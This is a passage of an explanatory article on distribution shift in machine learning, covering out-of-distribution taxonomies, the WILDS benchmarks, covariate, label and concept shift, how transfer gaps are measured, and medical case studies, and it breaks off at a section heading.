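# Related-distribution shift in machine learning: how far performance transfers to a neighbouring population

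## Related distributions and the other kinds of out-of-distribution data

In machine learning, related-distribution shift is a difference between the population that supplied a model's training data (the source population) and a neighbouring population on which people later use the model (the target population). The task stays the same. For example, a program that learned to find tumours in slides from one hospital may receive slides from another, and a program that names animal species may receive photographs from new cameras or a later year. Performance often falls after such a shift. Ordinary testing does not reveal the drop, because developers tend to test on a randomly chosen part of their own data. The problem occurs in medicine, satellite mapping, content moderation, code completion and most other fields where people use a model outside the setting that produced its data.

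When breast cancer spreads to the lymph nodes, pathologists look for it in thin, stained slices of tissue. *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, the paper that documents the CAMELYON dataset, describes digital images of 1,399 such slices from five medical centres in the Netherlands. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of ten datasets for studying distribution shift, uses part of that collection to test transfer between hospitals. It contains about 456,000 patches of 96 by 96 pixels, each labelled by whether it contains tumour. A model trains on patches from some of the hospitals and then classifies patches from a hospital that was not in its training data.

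The hospitals' slides differ in ways that have nothing to do with cancer. Laboratories stain tissue to different shades, which Koh and colleagues take to be the main source of variation, based on earlier work on similar datasets. Scanners differ too. *Head and Neck Cancer Detection in Digitized Whole-Slide Histology*, which used slides from two of the five centres, reports that Radboud University Medical Center scanned at 20-fold magnification and Utrecht at 40-fold, using machines from different manufacturers, although the pixel sizes were almost the same. Newer and larger models still pick up such differences. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten foundation models, which are large models pretrained for reuse in many tasks. In nine of them, the images that a model represented as most alike shared a medical centre more consistently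 than a type of cancer.

Here $x$ is an input, in this case a patch of tissue, and $y$ is its label. The training distribution, $P_{\text{train}}(x,y)$, gives the probability of each combination of input and label in the source population. The test distribution, $P_{\text{test}}(x,y)$, does the same for the data on which someone tests or uses the model. Ordinary learning theory assumes that the two distributions are identical and that every example is an independent draw. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how heavily current algorithms rely on this "independent and identically distributed" (IID) assumption.

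Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the model with the lowest average error on the training examples. It relies on the assumption that the training data and the data the model is used on come from the same distribution. If the assumption holds, the average training error approaches the true error as examples accumulate, so with enough data, low training error means low error in use. If it fails, the average still converges, but to the error at the hospitals that supplied the data, which doesn't account for patients at the new hospital.

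### Four kinds of out-of-distribution data

Test data are called in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they don't. Under the usual definition, any difference between the two distributions is enough. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) counts test data as OOD whenever $P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x,y)$.

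Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, object to this definition, which they call "difference-in-distribution". They find the term ambiguous and think the ambiguity is harmful because people might believe they have made progress on OOD data without realising that the progress holds only in limited cases. The definition covers almost everything. The mix of patients differs between any two hospitals, and between January and June at the same hospital, so nearly every real use of a model is out-of-distribution by this standard. A screen of random static is also out-of-distribution, and a method that works on "OOD data" might work on only one of these. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the broad definition but similarly concedes that the label does not by itself determine which mechanism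 changed.

In place of the single term Farquhar and Gal distinguish transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions.

A transformed distribution is made by altering existing examples. The standard case is ImageNet-C, a test set made by adding noise and other corruptions to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection for object recognition. The correct labels stay the same, since a grainy photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Mukhoti (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection*, characterises such data as a change in the images but not in the probability of each label given the image.

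The slides from the held-out Dutch hospital are an example of a related distribution. They are new data for the same task from a neighbouring source, not edited copies of the training slides. They may differ from the training slides in several ways at once that nobody chose or recorded.

Complement distributions contain inputs that belong to none of the training categories. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that is shown a fox. Both available labels are wrong, so the best the system can do is flag the input or decline to classify it.

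Synthetic distributions are artificial from the start. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) includes random noise among the inputs to a radar image classifier, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) uses a language model, Llama 3 70B, to write texts that stand in for unfamiliar inputs. Some cases arguably fit more than one type. The radar classifiers in the first paper learned from simulated images, so the real radar images were the unfamiliar ones, and the shift could be called either "related" or "synthetic".

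Progress on one type of out-of-distribution data need not carry over to the others, partly because the types call for different behaviour. A cat-and-dog classifier should hold back when shown a fox, but a tumour detector should give the right answer on a slide from a new hospital. A system that rejected every slide from an unfamiliar scanner would be excellent at detecting strange inputs but useless to the hospital that had installed it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that a popular family of detection methods, which rely on the features or the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier, is poorly suited even to detection.

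Models should give correct answers on both transformed and related data, but success on one is weak evidence of success on the other. Koh and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models withstood image corruptions but not the move from one dataset to another. They also cite a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently reduced it on real satellite images. A plausible reason is that training on one disturbance, such as noise, teaches a model to tolerate that disturbance but not a different one, such as a change of stain. Some evidence points the other way, since training with artificial blur improved performance on photographs that really were blurry. But in that case the artificial change resembled the real one, and a developer who knows only that the next hospital will be different can't choose a transformation to match.

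Researchers who know how a test was built can also make progress that applies only to that test. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney examined methods for answering questions about pictures, using a dataset whose designers had made the common answers differ between training and testing. Most published methods relied on knowing this. For instance, where "no" was the common answer in training, they answered mostly "yes". A method that generated answers at random beat the state of the art on some types of question.

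### Domains and mixtures of domains

To describe related distributions more exactly it helps to divide data by origin. A domain is one identifiable source of data: a hospital, a camera, a year, a user. In *WILDS* each example carries a record $d$ of its domain next to its input and label, and each domain has a distribution of its own, $P_d$. The number of domains ranges from five hospitals in the tumour dataset to 120,084 molecular scaffolds (groups of molecules with a similar structure) in a dataset for drug discovery. Koh and colleagues then treat training and test data as two mixtures of the same list of domains:

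$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

The weight $q_d$ is the share of the data that comes from domain $d$, and the weights in each mixture add up to one. Training and testing now differ only in these weights.

Suppose first that every domain in the test mixture had a weight of zero in training. This is the problem of unseen domains, which the literature calls domain generalization, and the tumour dataset is an instance of it. Suppose instead that every test domain also appeared in training, but in another proportion. That is subpopulation shift. The example in *WILDS* is a collection of online comments in which the task is to recognise toxic ones and the domains are the demographic groups that a comment mentions, some of them rare in the training data. (The groups overlap, since one comment can mention several, so the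 fit with the formula is loose.)

The two situations can occur together. In another of the datasets, the task is to identify how land or buildings are used in satellite images. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, so the test years are new, but both sets include the same five world regions in unequal numbers. Some cases fall between the two situations because a test domain has a tiny but nonzero training weight.

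If a model's average error in domain $d$ is $R_d$, its error on the test mixture is the weighted average $\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} R_d$. Suppose a model errs on 4% of cases from hospital A and 12% of cases from hospital B. If 90% of test cases come from A, its overall error is 4.8%. If 90% come from B, its overall error is 11.2%, although the model performs exactly as before in each hospital. Under subpopulation shift, no re-weighting can push the overall error above that of the worst domain. This is a good reason to judge models by their worst domain, as Koh and colleagues typically do for this kind of shift.

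Error on an unseen domain has no such upper bound. The error at a new hospital had zero weight in training, and the formula does not relate the hospital's distribution $P_d$ to the others. Koh and colleagues describe the relation informally, writing that, to make the problem tractable, the training and test domains are "typically similar to each other".

### Which part of the distribution changed

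Domains record where the data came from. What changed between one hospital and the next is a separate matter, and the usual way to describe it starts from the fact that any joint distribution factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

$P(x)$ is the distribution of inputs, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each label given an input. In the other factorisation, $P(y)$ is the frequency of each label, and $P(x \mid y)$ is the distribution of inputs with a given label.

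In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a hospital may treat older patients than the one that supplied the training data, but patients of the same age with the same test results have the same risk at both. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists differences in scanners and imaging protocols as common causes. However, these differences fit the definition only if two images that look the same carry the same probability of disease at both sites. The definition fails if tumour under one laboratory's pale stain looks like healthy tissue under another's.

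In label shift $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. Medical authors often call it prevalence shift. The disease is more common or rarer at the new site, but sick patients look the same at both sites, and so do healthy ones. Suppose a scan finding occurs in 80% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it. At a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, a patient with the finding has the disease with probability 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%. In a screening programme where 5% have it, this probability, $P(y \mid x)$, falls to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%, even though $P(x \mid y)$ is unchanged.

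Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label. The term is best kept for changes in $P(y \mid x)$ that new label frequencies do not explain. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) describes one form, annotation shift, in which the definition of a class changes, or the policy or experience of the people who assign the labels. If one hospital counts a small cluster of stray cells as a metastasis and another does not, the same patch is positive in the first and negative in the second. Making the model robust to stain differences would not help, and according to the paper, the remedy may be a slow recalibration of the labels or partial relabelling. Tamang and colleagues also use "concept shift" for the arrival of entirely new classes, which would be complement data in Farquhar and Gal's terms.

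Each of the first two definitions assumes that one factor stays fixed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out that covariate shift is a useful model only if $P(y \mid x)$ really is stable, and label shift only if the features typical of each class are. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes a similar problem in medical imaging. Simple recalibration of a model's outputs can often correct for a change in prevalence, but it assumes that nothing else has changed. Methods that correct for a new scanner fail when prevalence has changed instead.

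Real moves between hospitals can combine all of these, or fall outside them, as when a disease takes a different anatomical form in the target population and $P(x \mid y)$ changes. Benchmarks sometimes remove one cause by design. The tumour dataset in *WILDS* has equal numbers of positive and negative patches in its training and test sets, so a difference in how common tumours are cannot explain any loss of accuracy there.

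AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because each comparison takes one case from each class, label shift alone does not change AUC.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 of the patients to whom it assigns a 30% risk have the disease. A model trained at the specialist clinic that still predicted 89% in the screening programme would be badly calibrated, even with its AUC unchanged. This matters because, as *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) explains, calibrated probabilities allow a system to assess risk and to abstain when its confidence is low.

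### What counts as related

There is no agreed numerical threshold for how close a target population must be to count as related. The nearest thing in the literature is the distinction between near and far out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which authors define differently. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines it by distance from the training examples in feature space. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* defines near data as coming from the same domain but different classes, and far data as coming from a different domain. Slides from a new hospital, with the same two classes as the training data, would probably be near by the first definition but do not fit comfortably into either category of the second.

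A better measure of distance might not predict how well performance transfers either. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* compared how outlying sets of images appeared to a detector with how accurately the classifiers handled them, and found that the two were not well correlated. A model can do well on data that a detector rates as outlying and poorly on data it rates as typical.

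Calling a distribution related means judging that the task is the same and that good transfer is reasonable to demand. For the second judgement, *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (2023) offers the idea of an "intended distribution", which covers the inputs a classifier is likely to see in the real world. The training pictures may all show birds in trees while the intended distribution includes birds on water or snow. The pictures don't reveal this, so somebody has to decide what the classifier is for. It is also unreasonable to demand transfer to every distribution because, as Yu and colleagues observe, no model can generalise to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to its training distribution.

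The Dutch slides meet both conditions. The question about each patch is the same in every hospital, and any hospital would expect a newly hired pathologist to go on recognising tumours despite an unfamiliar stain. Lymph nodes in which the cancer has spread from the skin instead of the breast are a less clear case. One researcher could reasonably call this the same task and treat a drop in accuracy as a failure of the model, while another could call it a new task and treat the same drop as the result of using the model for something it was not built to do. Farquhar and Gal offer a template for stating the scope of the shift a study considers, so that readers can at least see which judgement the researchers made.

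## Measuring how much performance is lost

The drop in a model's accuracy from the source population to the target population is an obvious measure of the performance lost to a shift, but it can mislead because the target data may simply be harder.

Koh and colleagues use wheat to illustrate the problem. Plant breeders want to count wheat heads, the grain-bearing tips of the plants, in overhead photographs of fields. Suppose a model trained to find them in European fields does worse in North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart. If the North American fields are denser, a model trained there would also do poorly, and the drop would overstate the damage done by the shift.

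Let $A(S \to T)$ be the accuracy of a model that trains on population $S$ and faces test data from population $T$. With $S$ as the source and $T$ as the target, the simple subtraction splits into two parts:

$$A(S \to S) - A(S \to T) = \big[A(T \to T) - A(S \to T)\big] + \big[A(S \to S) - A(T \to T)\big]$$

The first bracket is the performance the model loses by training on the wrong population. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two populations, which can be positive or negative.

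Prediction error can differ between populations simply because the outcome is more common in one of them. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, predicted which patients at five Dutch hospitals would die within 30 days of a heart-valve procedure. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. Death rates ranged from 2.7% at one hospital to 3.9% at another. Predicting the hospital's own death rate $p$ for every patient would give a Brier score of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.026 at the first hospital and 0.037 at the second. The error is about 40% higher at the second hospital, although the predictions use only the death rate at both.

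A transfer gap is performance in an in-distribution comparison minus performance on the target population, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which comparison was used.

### Five in-distribution comparisons

Koh and colleagues describe five comparisons for measuring this loss. The cleanest is test-to-test, in which a second model is trained on target data and tested on the same target test set as the original model. Because the test data are identical, any difference between the models comes from their training data. However, a fair comparison needs a target training set as large as the source one, and someone with that much labelled data from, for example, a new hospital would have little need to transfer a model there. Koh and colleagues could not use this comparison for any of the ten *WILDS* datasets.

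Mixed-to-test needs only a moderate amount of labelled target data. The second model is trained on a mixture of source and target data and evaluated on the target test set, so the test data still stays fixed. Researchers usually replace some source examples with target ones to keep the training set the same size. This method can understate the gap, because the second model has to fit both populations rather than just the target. But if the mixed model does well on both, the shift is at least solvable in principle by a single model of that kind.

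The train-to-train comparison subtracts the original model's score on the target population from its score on new examples from the source population. It doesn't require training a second model or collecting target data for training. However, it does not separate the effect of the shift from a difference in difficulty between the two populations. Koh and colleagues accept it when a dataset has many domains that are randomly split between training and testing, since neither set should then be harder on average.

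The average comparison, used for subpopulation shift, measures the gap between a model's average performance over everyone and its performance on the worst group. It needs only group labels in the test data, which is useful when the groups are too small to train on separately. But the worst group may also be the hardest one, and this method involves no retraining to check for that.

In a random split, researchers pool the source and target data, divide them at random and train a new model on a training set of the original size. This method is simple and doesn't need a large target set, but the new model is tested on a mixture of both populations, so the comparison again doesn't control for difficulty.

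Two of these comparisons can give very different gaps for the same model. Suppose a model is trained on hospital A's X-rays to detect fractures. It is right on 90% of new X-rays from A and 80% of those from hospital B, a train-to-train gap of 10 points. A second model, trained on the same number of X-rays but with half from each hospital, is right on 84% of the same X-rays from B. The mixed-to-test gap is only 4 points, so most of the 10-point gap is probably because B's X-rays are harder.

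The train-to-train gap can also understate the loss. If B's X-rays are easy, the first model might score 88% there and the second 95%. The train-to-train gap would then be 2 points and the mixed-to-test gap 7, so a hospital that looked only at the train-to-train gap would miss most of the loss.

The wheat data in *WILDS* are a real example, with 6,515 images from 47 photographic sessions in 12 countries. The training images come from Europe and the test images from Australia and North America. In the train-to-train comparison, accuracy fell from 77.1% to 51.2%, a gap of 25.9 points. For the mixed-to-test comparison, Koh and colleagues moved half of the test images into training and tested on the rest. The mixed model scored 63.3% and the model trained only on European images scored 49.6%, a gap of 13.7 points. Testing both models on the same images removed nearly half of the original gap.

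### Losses in the WILDS datasets

The table gives the main gaps that Koh and colleagues published in 2021. All the models used standard training and are small and old by today's standards, so the numbers are best treated as historical. The numbers are percentages, except those for the poverty data, which are correlations.

| Dataset and shift | Measure | Comparison | In-distribution | Target | Gap |
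|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: tumours, new hospital | Accuracy | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| iWildCam: animal species, new cameras | Macro F1 | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| GlobalWheat: wheat heads, new countries | Accuracy, averaged over sessions | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| Py150: code completion, new codebases | Accuracy on class and method names | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |
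| RxRx1: genetic treatment of cells, new batches | Accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA: molecular activity, new scaffolds | Average precision | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
| FMoW: land use, later years | Accuracy in worst region | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap: wealth, new countries | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
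| CivilComments: toxic comments, demographic groups | Accuracy in worst group | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| Amazon: star ratings, new reviewers | Accuracy for reviewer at 10th percentile | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |

The rows don't form a ranking, because both the measures and the comparisons differ.

Camelyon17 is a dataset of lymph-node slides from five Dutch hospitals. The *WILDS* version uses 50 slides, ten from each. Three hospitals supply 302,436 patches for training, a fourth supplies 34,904 for choosing between versions of the model, and the fifth supplies 85,054 for the test. A patch counts as positive if its central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour.

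The 22.9-point gap may overstate the accuracy lost at a typical new hospital, because Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital as the target for having the most distinctive-looking patches. The 93.2% also comes from patches on the same 30 slides that supplied the training patches, and a new slide from one of those three hospitals might well be harder. In a mixed-to-test check, Koh and colleagues moved one of the target hospital's ten slides into training. Accuracy on the other nine was 82.9%, compared with 71.0% for models trained without slides from that hospital. This gap of about 12 points probably underestimates the loss, since one slide provides very little training data from the hospital. Accuracy at the target hospital also varied widely between training runs.

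The iWildCam dataset has 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, which are fixed cameras, triggered by heat or motion, that ecologists use to monitor wildlife. A model must give each photograph one of 182 labels, including "empty" for the roughly 35% that show no animal. The model trains on photographs from 243 cameras. The in-distribution test uses the same cameras on different days, and the target test uses 48 other cameras with different backgrounds, lighting, angles and mixes of animals.

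Macro F1 is a measure that gives rare species as much weight as common ones. For one species, let $TP$ be the number of photographs that the model correctly assigns to it, $FP$ the number that it wrongly assigns to it, and $FN$ the number of photographs of the species that it misses. The F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

A species' F1 score is 1 if the model makes no mistakes about that species and 0 if it never identifies it correctly. Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores over all species, so an antelope that appears ten times counts as much as a turkey that appears ten thousand times. Koh and colleagues prefer it to accuracy because rare and endangered species are often the most important to monitor.

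The size of the measured loss depends heavily on the metric. Macro F1 fell by 16 points on the new cameras, but accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. The models still did fairly well on empty frames and common animals, and most of the loss was probably on rarer ones. Another set of 32 new cameras, which Koh and colleagues used to choose between versions of the model, gave a higher macro F1 (37.4) but a much lower accuracy (62.7%), so which set of new cameras is harder also depends on the metric. This is partly because the share of empty photographs differs between cameras, and partly because macro F1 covers only the species that appear in a given test set.

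Py150 contains 150,000 Python files from 8,421 public repositories. The model predicts the next token, a word or symbol of code, in repositories it has not seen. The 7.5-point gap in the table is for class and method names, which programmers mostly use code completion for. The gap is smaller over all tokens, at 4.9 points (74.5% to 69.6%), because punctuation and keywords are the same in every project.

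Part of the gap for Amazon reviewers is noise. The test set has 75 reviews from each reviewer, so the model would score badly on some reviewers by chance even if it were equally good for all of them. Koh and colleagues calculated that the reviewer at the 10th percentile would then have an accuracy of 65.4%. The average was 71.9%, so chance can explain about 6.5 of the 18 points.

### Shifts that cost little

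These ten gaps can't be used to estimate how much performance drops under a typical shift, because Koh and colleagues selected for large gaps. They included a dataset in *WILDS* only if standard models did substantially worse after the shift, and they describe several real shifts that they examined and left out.

One of these datasets, BDD100K, contains driving images, and the task was to identify which kinds of object appear in each. Koh and colleagues found no substantial drop in performance across different users, weather, times or locations. Other researchers had found drops on the same data for harder tasks, such as locating each object, so the size of the loss depends on the task as well as the shift. On Amazon and Yelp reviews, many of the shifts to other product categories, later years or new users caused only modest drops.

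In another case, the shift did not cause the large disparity between groups. Under New York's stop-and-frisk policy, police stopped pedestrians on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Koh and colleagues, who oppose the policy as discriminatory, used records of these stops to compare how well a model predicts whether pedestrians in different groups have a weapon. They set the model's threshold so that it found 60% of all the weapons. Among the white pedestrians it flagged, 36.2% had a weapon, compared with 13.5% of the Black pedestrians it flagged.

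An average comparison would show a big gap here. Koh and colleagues ran a test-to-test comparison by training a model only on stops of Black pedestrians. The figure for that group was 13.1%, no better than before. A model for the Bronx, the borough with the worst results, also did no better than the general model. They suggest that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. More training data from those groups would not fix the noise.

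The last example is predicting where two proteins, MAX and JUND, bind to DNA in different cell types. When Koh and colleagues used each cell type in turn as the target, the average precision for MAX fell only from 64.9 to 59.6, which they did not consider significant. For JUND it fell from 54.1 to 42.9. With liver cells as the only target, the score for MAX fell from 68.3 to 45.0, so testing on liver alone would have greatly overstated the protein's average loss.

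### Recent medical results

More recent medical results also range from no visible loss to near-total failure. In *Auto-MD-bench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build prediction models from patient records. Each agent was a program in which a language model wrote, ran and revised code for up to 12 hours per attempt. Most of the resulting models were ensembles of decision trees. For five of the 15 tasks, the test patients came from a different cohort, hospital or period than the training patients.

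Zhou and colleagues rescale each raw score $m$ before comparing results:

$$s = \frac{m - m_0}{1 - m_0}$$

Here $m_0$ is the score of an uninformative prediction, and any model that scores below it gets zero. The value of $m_0$ is 0.5 for AUC and for concordance, a similar ranking measure for survival times. The fraction of performance retained is the rescaled score on the shifted task divided by the rescaled score on the corresponding task without the shift. Rescaling makes losses in ranking look larger, which is reasonable because an uninformative prediction already scores 0.5. For example, the agent AI Scientist v2 built models of breast cancer recurrence whose concordance was 0.694 without a shift and 0.666 on patients from a separate clinical trial. The second score is 96% of the first, but the ratio is 85% after rescaling.

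Performance barely changed in two of the shifted tasks. The first was predicting in-hospital deaths among intensive-care patients in eICU, a database from 208 American hospitals. The ratios were 99–100% at hospitals not used in training. The second was predicting breast cancer deaths in SEER, an American cancer registry. The available ratios were 97–103% for patients diagnosed later than those in the training data.

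These results are fairly strong because the shifted and unshifted tasks used the same test patients, so they were equally difficult, as in a mixed-to-test comparison. The models without the shift also had more training data. In eICU, for example, they had 94,823 intensive-care stays against 83,626. Neither the extra data nor familiarity with the test hospitals made much difference.

Models that predict the onset of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, kept only 41–63% of the unshifted score at a new hospital. The 63% comes from a single valid run. A simple baseline model kept 52%, so the loss was not limited to models built by agents.

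This ratio is not directly comparable with the others. The sepsis score is a utility, with $m_0$ equal to zero, that rewards timely alarms and penalises false and missed ones. It therefore depends on the model's alarm threshold as well as on how well the model ranks patients. The two tasks may also differ in difficulty, because the unshifted score covers 8,068 patients from two hospitals, A and B, while the shifted score covers only the 4,000 from B. If sepsis is harder to predict at B, some of the drop would occur even for a model trained there.

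Some of the loss seems to occur because the models were not trained on patients from hospital B. When 500 labelled patients from that hospital were added to the training data, the baseline's score on the same 4,000 test patients rose from 0.199 to 0.248, and that of Codex, one of the agents, rose from 0.231 to 0.299. The score of another agent, Autoresearch, fell from 0.268 to 0.253. The eICU models transferred much better, plausibly because they were trained on data from many hospitals and the sepsis models on data from only one.

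Azam (2025), in *When Validation Fails*, reports a worse case. A model trained to predict blood pressure on one database of patient records, MIMIC-III, was tested on patients from another, eICU. Its typical error for systolic pressure rose from 14.84 to 18.69 mmHg. Its $R^2$, the share of the variation between patients that the predictions explain, fell from 0.248 to −0.024. A negative value means that predicting the average for everyone would have worked better.

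Azam then repeated the test with only the 16 measurements that both databases record. $R^2$ fell further, to −0.115, but the typical error improved to 17.32 mmHg. $R^2$ compares the squared error with the spread of blood pressures among the test patients, so it can't fall while the error shrinks on a fixed set of patients. The spread presumably differed between the two tests. This is a reason to report the error in its original units alongside any relative score.

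### What a trustworthy measurement needs

Testing on one target domain may not be enough to measure how much performance is lost. In Camelyon17, the same models scored 70.3% at the test hospital and 84.9% at the hospital used to choose between model versions, although neither hospital had supplied training data. Choosing versions this way somewhat favours the second hospital, but Koh and colleagues still conclude that testing at a single new hospital may be insufficient.

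A good result at one hospital can be as misleading as a bad one. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, studied six groups of patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver, at centres in the United States, Europe and Japan. The more two groups differed, the worse the calibration of a model trained on one and applied to the other, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for patients who had only surgery and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. Models in this field are commonly tested at one or two outside hospitals, and a model may pass because those hospitals resemble the one that supplied its training data.

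When only a few domains are available, researchers can hold out each one in turn as the target and train on the others. Yu and colleagues describe this "leave-one-domain-out" design as the protocol of DomainBed, a widely used benchmark for image classification. Azizmalayeri and colleagues applied it to their five heart hospitals and found that predictions were worse at the outside hospital than in internal testing in four of the five rotations. After they reweighted the outside patients to resemble the training patients, the gap shrank or vanished for three of those four hospitals but remained more pronounced for the fourth. A study with a single outside hospital could have reached any of these conclusions, depending on which hospital it used.

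The confidence interval around a result should also treat the domain, here a hospital, as the unit. With 85,054 test patches from one hospital, the usual 95% interval for an accuracy of 70.3% is about ±0.3 points. That interval covers only the uncertainty about accuracy at that hospital, and accuracy at the next might be 15 points higher. Repeated training runs don't capture differences between hospitals either, since they measure only the variation caused by randomness in training.

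The 95% interval for the wheat data is much wider when it accounts for similarities between sessions at the same institution. The data contain 21 test sessions, with gaps from 1.2 to 31.0 points. If each session counts as one observation, the mean gap is 13.7 points and the interval runs from about 10 to 17. But 11 of the sessions come from one Australian university and four from one in Kansas, and sessions at the same institution share sensors, growing conditions and varieties of wheat. If each of the five institutions counts as one observation, the mean hardly changes but the interval runs from about 2 to 26 points. The wider interval still assumes that the five institutions are roughly a random sample of the places where people might use the model.

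An average over domains should be reported with the result for the worst domain. The European model's lowest accuracy in any wheat session was 16.0%, at a site in Arizona, far below its average of 49.6%. The worst result also needs an in-distribution comparison, because the domain may be hard even without a shift. The mixed model reached only 34.7% in the same session, partly because leaves hid many of the wheat heads. When there are many small domains, the worst one will look bad partly by chance, as with the Amazon reviewers. Two of the Australian wheat sessions had eight test images or fewer.

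A model can also perform poorly on part of a domain. At one of the Dutch heart hospitals, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that errors grew slowly as patients became less like the training patients, then jumped in the least similar tenth. Someone who saw only the hospital's average would think the model was mediocre for everyone, when it was acceptable for most patients and poor for a few.

Researchers also need validation data separate from the target data to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. If they make these choices on the target data, information about the target leaks into the model and the gap looks smaller than it would be for a real user. Yu and colleagues note that DomainBed demonstrated gains from this kind of leakage. Koh and colleagues instead validated on a separate set of shifted data, such as the data from the fourth hospital in Camelyon17.

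The choice of tuning data can change the measured gap considerably. When Koh and colleagues tuned the Camelyon17 models on patches from the training hospitals instead, in-distribution accuracy rose to 98.7% and accuracy at the target hospital fell to 65.8%. The gap grew from 22.9 to 32.9 points, although the hospitals were the same. On most of the other datasets where they tried both options, the choice made little difference. DomainBed's developers, by contrast, got better results on the target when they tuned on source data. Koh and colleagues think this might be because DomainBed has fewer domains, which can be very different from each other (cartoons and photographs, for example), so one shifted set is a poor guide to another. There is no general rule, so anyone reporting a gap should state which data they used for tuning.

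Large pretrained models may also have already seen the target data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that the standard benchmarks are too easy for models such as CLIP, which learned from a huge collection of captioned images, and suggests that similar images in the pretraining data may be one reason. A small gap could then mean that the model has already seen the target population. In Py150, Koh and colleagues guarded against this by assigning every repository in the public collection their code model had learned from to the training set, and none to the test set. This is possible only when a model's developers disclose what it was trained on.

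## Separating the causes of a loss

A transfer gap shows how much performance a model loses but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. If a new hospital has more of the kind of patients on whom the model always performed poorly, the model's developers may be able to retrain it on the old data with more weight on those patients. If the same findings point to a different diagnosis at the new hospital, the old labels are misleading and the hospital probably needs new ones.

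Researchers usually split the performance gap into a part caused by a change in the mix of cases (covariate shift) and a part caused by a change in the relation between input and label (concept shift).

### Changed mix and changed relation

Suppose 80% of the scans at an old site are easy and 20% are hard. A model is right on 95% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90.0%. At a new site, only 40% of the scans are easy, and the model is right on 93% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. Its accuracy there is 0.4 × 93 + 0.6 × 60 = 73.2%, which is 16.8 points lower.

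One way to split the gap is to change the mix first. With the new site's mix and the old site's accuracies, the model would score 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80.0%, so the mix accounts for 10.0 points and the relation for the other 6.8. Changing the accuracies first is equally legitimate. The model would then score 0.8 × 93 + 0.2 × 60 = 86.4%, so the relation accounts for 3.6 points and the mix for 13.2.

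The two answers differ because the causes interact. Accuracy fell by 10 points on hard scans and by 2 on easy ones, so overall accuracy falls more at a site with many hard scans. The answers differ by 3.2 points, which is the 40% of cases that moved from easy to hard multiplied by the 8-point difference between the two falls. Both causes jointly produce these 3.2 points, and any order of calculation assigns them by convention.

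*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses the mix-first order and adds a search for subgroups in which performance fell sharply. The user chooses in advance how large a subgroup and how large a fall would matter in practice. The search is useful because an average can hide large losses in some subgroups. In the example, the 6.8-point loss combines a small loss on easy scans with a serious one on hard scans.

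The split also depends on how detailed the case descriptions are. If the new site's hard scans contain smaller tumours than the old site's, the 10-point fall on hard scans may be another change of mix, within that category. Recording tumour size would move those points from "relation" to "mix". Retraining may be unable to fix even a real change in the relation, as with the stop-and-frisk records.

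### Importance weighting

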